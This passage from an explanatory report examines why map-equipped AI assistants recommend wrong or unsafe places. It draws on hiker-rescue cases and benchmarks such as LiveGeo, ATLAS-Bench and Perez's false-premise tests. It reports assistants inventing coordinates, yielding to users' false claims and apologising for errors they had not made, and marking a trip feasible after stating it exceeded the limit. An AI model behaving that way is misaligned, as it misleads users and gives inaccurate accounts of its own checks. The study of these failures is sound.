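Such distances are plausible because rural areas often have very few providers. *Community-level determinants of buprenorphine provider availability* counted providers of buprenorphine, a medicine for opioid addiction, in US postal areas. At least one provider worked in 64.6% of urban areas but only 9.6% of rural ones. So in most rural areas, when a user asks for a provider in their postal area, an assistant should say that there isn't one and name the nearest provider elsewhere.

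### Why errors cost more

In mountains, a place can be real and close enough but still dangerous for the person asking. According to Great Walks' *A.I leads Polish hikers astray* (2026), two hikers in Poland's Tatra Mountains asked ChatGPT for a faster route to a valley. It sent them onto a steep, exposed traverse that requires scrambling skills they didn't have. An assistant that chooses the shortest route can make this kind of error even if its distances are right.

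Other hikers have needed rescue after following an assistant's advice:

- Three novices who planned a climb of Mount Shasta in California with Gemini became stranded, and one was injured, according to OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026).
- A chatbot recommended a mountain in Zhejiang, China, without warning about the difficulty or equipment. The man who followed its advice was injured and trapped, according to OECD's *AI Hiking Recommendation Leads to Rescue of Unprepared Hiker in Zhejiang* (2026).
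- Futurism reports that two hikers near Vancouver who had used ChatGPT and Google Maps ran into snow in flat-soled sneakers. Rescuers brought them boots.

These are relevance failures because the places were real. The two OECD summaries are AI-generated, and news outlets don't report hikes that go well, so these cases don't establish an error rate.

Altitude and weak phone signal make it harder to recover from a mistake. Gongora Meza warned that travellers in the Andes could end up at 4,000 metres without oxygen or a signal, and so unable to search again or call for help. Small errors also matter more. The BBC also reported that ChatGPT gave a couple the wrong operating hours for a mountain ropeway in Japan, which left them stuck at the top in the dark. Fialka argues that travellers who don't check such details are to blame, and points out that the ropeway's official website would have given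 the closing time. Fialka's argument is fair, but travellers have to check before they lose their signal.

Even when it poses no danger, an error wastes more time where there are few alternatives. In a city, someone who finds a café closed may need five minutes to reach another, while Birdeye's example of a 30-minute drive in the wrong direction wastes an hour there and back. If a phone call takes two minutes and always reveals a mistake, calling first saves time on average when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time it would waste, is more than two minutes. That chance must be above 40% for the city café but only above about 3% for the rural drive. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, it makes sense to phone before the drive but not before walking to the café. Olorunfemi and colleagues' app advises users to confirm services before travelling, although OpenStreetMap's telephone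 numbers and opening hours are less complete outside major cities.

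## Why assistants with map tools still choose the wrong place

An assistant that can look up every café near the user and calculate the walking time to each may still recommend the wrong one. It may search for the wrong thing, skip a check, or find the right fact and then ignore it.

### A benchmark with working map tools

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,237 tasks in Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town. One of its sample requests is almost identical to the running example, with the walk measured from Oxford Street. The assistants work in a simulation of these cities, built mainly from Google's data, with 1,376 places and about 107,000 stored routes. Their 31 tools include place search, routing, weather, opening status and local notices.

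Zhou and colleagues tested nine models and allowed each up to 200 steps per task. The table gives the success rates for the 1,088 static tasks, in which nothing changes while the assistant works.

| Type of task | What the assistant has to do | Average of nine models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Identify a place from a street photograph and clues | 23.5% | 37.1% |
| Discovery | Find a place that meets several conditions | 24.1% | 38.0% |
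| Mobility planning | Decide whether a trip is possible and plan it | 22.0% | 31.4% |
| Multi-entity | Choose a meeting place for several people | 30.8% | 43.8% |
| Long-horizon | Plan a trip of two to five days | 3.4% | 8.7% |
| Safety-aware | Choose a place that current hazards don't rule out | 12.9% | 19.8% |
| Region-aware | Choose a place that also fits local practices or conditions | 21.5% | 28.2% |

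Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best overall result, 27.8%. It also did best on discovery, the type that includes the café request, with 65 correct answers out of 171.

An assistant passes a discovery task only if the name and coordinates it submits match the same entry on a hidden list of acceptable answers. The researchers start with a target café and gather similar places nearby. Software then looks for the smallest set of extra conditions that singles out the target. An assistant that overlooks one condition can easily choose one of the similar places nearby, and it gets no partial credit.

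Zhou and colleagues list supporting evidence among their general criteria, but their detailed rules don't require it for discovery tasks, so an assistant could pass by guessing correctly. In safety-aware tasks, the assistant must obtain every relevant safety notice, repeat each one word for word and add no safety information of its own. Claude Opus 5 chose the right place in 29 of the 121 safety-aware tasks but passed only 21, because it didn't report the evidence correctly in the other eight. More often, assistants had the evidence but chose the wrong place. Gemini 3.7 Flash met the evidence requirement in 50.4% of these tasks and chose the right place in 17.4%.

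The discovery scores don't directly measure the share of users who would get a suitable café. Weaker models often ended a run without a valid answer, which counts as a failure but sends nobody to the wrong place. This helps explain why Kimi K3 scored only 6.4%. The answer key can also be doubtful. In one task, a user near Kabukicho in Tokyo insisted on gluten-free food, but the accepted answer was a hotel, and the record the assistant saw for it didn't mention gluten-free food. On the other hand, the simulated London has only 212 places, so an assistant in the real city would have far more wrong cafés to choose from.

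### Where the choices went wrong

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the main cause of each failure. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each failed run and proposed causes, Claude Opus 5 reviewed them and picked the main one, and three people screened the results. Both models were among the nine tested, so some of the failures they assessed were their own. Four causes account for 82.5% of the failures in static tasks.

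| Main cause | Share of failures | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence hallucination | 37.3% | The decision rests on a claim that the available evidence doesn't support, or contradicts | GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right venue in Cape Town but, without looking it up, gave its coordinates as 0, 0, a point in the Atlantic |
| Intent-to-search failure | 20.4% | The assistant turns the user's requirements into the wrong searches, filters or checks | After a search for gluten-free restaurants found nothing, Claude Opus 5 searched for "fine dining western" |
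| Discriminative verification failure | 16.1% | The assistant misses or misapplies the check that separates the right candidate from similar ones | The user wanted a park, and a DeepSeek model chose a place that the map listed primarily as a nature reserve |
| Evidence integration failure | 8.7% | The assistant has the relevant facts but doesn't combine them | The user wanted a department store that opens by 9 am, and Claude Opus 5 chose Selfridges while stating that it opens at 10 |

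The other 17.5% of failures came from poor spatial reasoning, misread photographs and a preference for famous landmarks, so spatial reasoning was the main cause of only a small part of the failures.

"Evidence hallucination" can occur even when the place is real. In the Cape Town example, the venue was real and correct, but the assistant invented its coordinates, which is an attribute fabrication. The category also covers claims that happen to be true but that the assistant had no evidence for, such as calling a café quiet without having read anything about its noise level.

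In other benchmarks, incomplete searching accounts for more of the errors. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models map tools and about 200,000 social media posts and comments covering some 3,600 places. On the hardest tasks, the models scored 86.4% for staying faithful to the data but only 64.6% for gathering the information they needed. Most of their failed tool calls were too broad or too imprecise, so they returned cut-off lists, errors or nothing useful. Few had the wrong format.

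These findings may describe two stages of the same mistake, in which an assistant stops searching before it has every fact and then answers as if it had them all. *VeriTrip* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, describes cases in which an assistant accepted a wrong detail when it should have searched again. *EVGeoQA* (2026), which includes searches for charging stations, also found that models explored too little. When the models had a lot of text about several places, they often attached one place's details to another. An assistant that has read about eight cafés could similarly give one café's booking policy as another's.

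### One exact operation and six conditions

With a good set of map tools, GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 99.3% of LimoBench's questions about single spatial operations. The best score on discovery was 38.0%. Discovery is harder because a request for a café combines many conditions, and the assistant has to find and check each one.

The running example has six. As with the claims in Google's AI Overviews, small error rates add up. If an assistant handles each condition correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all six right with probability p⁶:

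0.993⁶ ≈ 0.96

0.85⁶ ≈ 0.38

An assistant that handled every condition as reliably as Luna handles a distance question would succeed 96% of the time. If it handled each condition correctly 85% of the time, it would succeed only 38% of the time. The match with 38.0% is a coincidence, because real errors aren't independent and the number of conditions varies.

The conditions are also harder than LimoBench's questions. A question about the distance between two places specifies the calculation, and the map contains all the data needed. But no map tool measures quietness, and the booking policy may be on a web page that the assistant has to find.

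Success rates also fall within a single benchmark as tasks combine more steps. Dong and colleagues report an average pass rate of 89.4% on single lookups, 57.7% on tasks that need several lookups and a calculation, and 40.2% when the assistant must also weigh further conditions. In LiveGeo's mobility tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash was 97.1% accurate at judging whether a trip was possible, but its routes met most of the individual requirements in only about a fifth of the tasks.

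The same problem occurs in professional map work. *GISAgentBench* (2026) has 349 tasks based on questions that working map analysts asked on a forum. The best of six assistants fully solved 32.7% of them. Most failures came from steps that were skipped or done in the wrong order, and few from badly formed tool calls. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a review of AI systems for satellite and map data, reports that success in one test of older models fell from 100% with one tool to between about 32% and 70% with ten, depending on how the researchers prompted the model.

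Scores can be much higher when the scoring is more forgiving. *ATLAS-Bench* (Zhang, Lang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Amap, tested 11 models on 1,200 requests based on real searches in three Chinese districts. The models could recommend several places, and a place counted as acceptable if evidence supported every required condition and the answer listed any preferences the place didn't meet. GLM-5.3 found at least one acceptable place for 85.3% of the requests that had one. A quarter of all the requests had only one condition, which also made them easier to satisfy than requests with six.

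GPT-6 Luna, which did so well on LimoBench, scored only 67.3% on this measure because it made just 1.25 recommendations per request on average and often made none. It had the best score for factual accuracy, 95.6%. GLM-5.3 made about three recommendations per request, but they met the conditions less well, scoring 56.9% on the researchers' measure of this, against 71.5% for Luna. Luna is probably the better choice for someone who will walk straight to the first café on the list, though someone who wants several to choose from might prefer GLM-5.3.

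### When conditions change during the task

A café can close between the assistant's search and the user's arrival. Zhou and colleagues tested how assistants cope with such changes by making a second version of 149 tasks, in which restaurants close, traffic builds up or someone changes their requirements. The assistant submits a first plan, the simulated clock moves forward, and the assistant can search again before giving its final answer.

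The average success rate was 19.1% when nothing changed. It fell to 5.7% when only events relevant to the task occurred, and to 4.0% when unrelated events occurred as well. Under the same two conditions, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 22.8% to 2.7% and 2.0%. Gemini 3.7 Flash fell much less, from 26.2% to 14.1% and 13.4%.

Stricter scoring explains part of the fall. To pass, an assistant must reach the right decision and repeat every relevant notice word for word, which travellers wouldn't ask for. But Gemini 3.7 Flash's decisions also got worse. It reached the right final decision in just 17.4% of the tasks that contained only relevant events.

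The changes in the tests also differ from those in an ordinary café request. Of the 309 relevant events, 188 were new requirements from the user or someone else in the group, and the assistant could learn about many of these only by checking a messaging app. Someone chatting with an assistant would normally tell it about a new requirement. Events such as closures and traffic delays are closer to what someone looking for a café would face.

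The assistants rarely checked for changes. They made 72% to 95% of their queries in the first third of the available time. In one run, Claude Opus 5 checked a restaurant called The Buttery at 11:14. The restaurant closed for a private function at 11:22, but Claude moved the clock to 12:30 and recommended it without checking again.

Assistants often made the wrong decision even after seeing every relevant event. When there were no unrelated events, they saw every relevant one in only 14.1% of runs, and 56.9% of those runs still ended in a wrong decision. With unrelated events, the figures were 11.8% and 60.1%. In more than a third of the runs where the assistant saw everything relevant, it reported the changes correctly and still decided wrongly. For example, Claude Opus 5 learned of a traffic delay, calculated that a trip would take 62 minutes and wrote that this exceeded the 56-minute limit,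 but then marked the trip as feasible.

Zhou and colleagues also gave three models all the necessary updates directly, which separates noticing a change from acting on it.

| Setting | Average success of three models |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 21.9% |
| Changes occur, and the assistant receives every update | 16.3% |
| Changes occur, and the assistant has to find them | 7.2% |
| The same, with unrelated changes as well | 5.4% |

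The biggest drop comes when the assistants have to find the changes themselves. An assistant that books a café table at noon for 8 p.m. should therefore check the café again before the user sets out. If the user is leaving at once, anything has much less time to change.

### Correct data and a user who is wrong

The user may also say something false, such as "There are lots of supermarkets near here." *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) tested whether models would stick to correct neighbourhood data when a user contradicted it. For one point each in Chicago, Paris and Hanoi, software worked out the area within walking distance along the streets and counted its residents, buildings and businesses. The models received these figures with an instruction to treat them as the source of truth.

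Perez asked three questions about each place and repeated the conversation ten times. The first two questions were about the data, and the third contained a false premise:

- **Chicago:** the user said there were supermarkets within an easy walk, but the data listed none.
- **Paris:** the user called the area one of the city's calmer, lower-density corners, but the data gave about 26,800 residents per square kilometre.
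- **Hanoi:** the user said hardly anyone lived there, but the data gave about 40,500 residents per square kilometre.

A model got one point for using the data to reject the premise and half a point for a hedged or partial correction. Across all the models, scores were 65% of the maximum in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi. In Chicago, the models only had to notice that the list contained no supermarket. The Hanoi premise was more persuasive because the area is full of shops and tourists.

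Some models read the data correctly and still accepted the user's premise. Llama 3.1 8B stated in its first two answers that the Chicago data showed no supermarket, then accepted the supermarkets the user mentioned in eight of ten conversations. Gemma 3 12B read the same data accurately, then apologised in six of ten conversations for a mistake it hadn't made. The smallest models did misread the data. One gave Hanoi's density as 48 people per square kilometre, and others mistook parking for convenience stores.

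Perez tested only small models that run on a single graphics card, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in a compressed form that may affect their behaviour. The newest, Gemma 4 12B, scored 22.5 to 23 points out of 30, while Gemma 3 at the same size scored 4, so larger current models may well do better. Having models write out their reasoning first made answers 2.6 to 4.6 times slower and didn't consistently help. The main judge was a language model, which agreed with a person on 85.0% of the claims they both labelled.

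If a user says of a café, "The place on the corner takes bookings, doesn't it?", an assistant may agree even if it has just read that the café doesn't take bookings. It should accept the user's requirements but check their claims about a café.

### A stepwise check for the café request

Most of these failures happen when the assistant moves from one stage to the next. A fixed procedure could stop it from going on until each stage is complete. For the running example, it would have seven steps:

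1. List every condition and mark it as required or preferred.
2. Fix the starting point.
3. Retrieve all the cafés that could be close enough.
4. Reject those beyond the limit, using route times.
5. Check the status and every other condition for each remaining café.
6. Reject every café that fails a required condition.
7. Recommend what is left, or say that nothing qualifies.

**Listing the conditions** addresses intent-to-search failures. In the gluten-free example, a written list would still have included "gluten-free" after the assistant began searching for Western restaurants. Zhang and colleagues attribute 33.7% of 1,826 failures to misunderstanding what the user wanted, more than to any other cause. The assistant can still misread the request when it writes the list, but it can show the list to the user, who may notice that a condition such as "quiet" is missing.

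**The starting point** in the sample request is too vague. Oxford Street is about 1.9 km long, so a café ten minutes from one end can be half an hour from the other. The assistant needs a landmark or the phone's location. ATLAS-Bench supplies the user's coordinates with every request, so it doesn't test how assistants establish the starting point.

Retrieval should begin with all cafés within 833 metres of the user in a straight line, the farthest they could walk in ten minutes. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 20 to 30, one model found an acceptable place for 82.6% of requests, up from 77.9%, but its factual accuracy fell from 76% to 72%. The percentages suggest a sample of about 100 requests, so chance could explain both changes. If the loss of accuracy is real, it is a reason to discard distant cafés before reading about the others.

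**Route times** should come from software, and LimoBench is the strongest evidence for this. Perez also argues that code should calculate such figures and the model should only interpret them. A LiveGeo case shows what can happen when a model relies on a district's name. Police had closed off an area with a radius of 500 metres in Newlands, a suburb of Cape Town. Qwen3.8-Max ruled out a restaurant because it was also in Newlands, although it was about 866 metres from the centre of the closed area.

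**Checking each condition** addresses evidence hallucination and discriminative verification failures. The assistant fills in a table with one row per café, and every entry is "yes", "no" or "unknown". A "yes" or "no" needs a source. If the assistant finds nothing about reservations, the entry stays "unknown". Separate rows should also make it harder to mix up two cafés. Here is a made-up example with five cafés that all lie inside the circle:

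| | Walk by route | Open on arrival | Vegetarian café | Takes reservations | Quiet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café C | 6 min | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, reviews mention loud music | Rejected |
| Café D | 7 min | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes, according to recent reviews | Possible |
| Café E | 13 min, around a railway | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |
| Café F | 9 min | No, closed on Mondays | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |
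| Café G | 8 min | Yes | No, serves meat | Not checked | Not checked | Rejected |

Ordinary software should reject the cafés that fail the user's requirements, which would address evidence integration failures. A program that compares an opening time of 10:00 with a limit of 09:00 can't repeat the Selfridges mistake, and one that compares 62 minutes with 56 can't mark the trip as feasible. *AlterAtlas* (Huang, Du and Zhang, 2026) provides modest support for a check after the first draft. It simulated how particular travellers would experience a day's walking plan and used the results to revise the plan. Experts compared 51 plans before and after revision and found that the revised ones suited the travellers significantly better.

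In this example, no café has passed every check. Only Café D hasn't been ruled out, so the assistant should say that it couldn't confirm whether Café D takes reservations and suggest calling. If Café D also failed, the assistant should say that nothing qualifies and offer the nearest alternative, such as Café E, which is 13 minutes away.

Assistants don't always do this. Zhang and colleagues included 196 requests that no place could satisfy because their required conditions conflicted. The models correctly recommended nothing for 87.5% of them in Chaoyang, a dense district of Beijing, but only 75.6% in Dabancheng, a sparsely served district of Urumqi. VOYGR's request for affordable rooftop bars in Gangnam produced the same kind of error.

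The best evidence that a fixed procedure helps overall comes from Spatial-Agent, a system that makes a structured plan before it uses map tools. According to *Trust Before Autonomy*, the older model GPT-4o mini answered 32.2% of a set of map questions correctly without tools. With map tools, an ordinary assistant built on the same model did worse, at 23.0%, while Spatial-Agent did better, at 45.2%.

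Simply splitting a request into parts can make the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues divided a couple's day trip in Beijing into seven requests. The plan became more detailed, but its score for meeting the conditions fell from 77.8% to 57.8%, and it failed the factual check. This was a single trip, divided by stage of the day, not by condition, but the result still suggests that each part needs its own check.

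### Failures the procedure would leave

The assistant would still depend on the map and the web pages being right. Spatial-Agent's developers examined 68 failures that occurred after its planning had improved. Poor data from map services caused 45.6% of them, mismatched search results caused another 33.8%, and none came from the plan itself. If the map wrongly lists a café as open, the assistant will accept it at every step.

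Sources can also contradict each other. In one LiveGeo task, a restaurant's record gave a maximum party size of seven, but the booking tool confirmed a reservation for eight. Grok 4.5 detected the conflict and recommended the restaurant anyway. A table that marks each condition "yes" or "no" needs a rule for such conflicts, and the safest is to treat the condition as unknown until someone calls the place to check.

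Assistants will still have difficulty judging whether a place is quiet. Zhang and colleagues found that models succeeded on 60.4% of requests with a required subjective condition, compared with 72.8% of those with a required factual one. Reviewers disagree about noise, and a café that is quiet at ten in the morning may be crowded at one. The assistant can report what recent reviewers wrote, but it shouldn't present that as a fact about how quiet the place will be when the user arrives.

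The model could also fill in the table wrongly. Software can check that every "yes" has a source and that a quoted sentence appears on the page, which should catch many invented details. Checking that the sentence supports the entry is much harder. For example, a review that says "we booked ahead for a group of twelve" doesn't prove that the café takes a reservation for two. In HalluHard, models often cited real papers for claims that weren't in them.

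Adding up the failures that each step addresses wouldn't predict the gain, because Zhou and colleagues give each failed run only one main cause, and a run that avoids an unsupported claim may still fail at a later check. Nobody has yet tested the whole procedure on requests for a nearby café. The first thing to measure would be how often it rejects suitable cafés, since an assistant that demands proof of every condition could, like GPT-6 Luna, be accurate but often recommend nothing.
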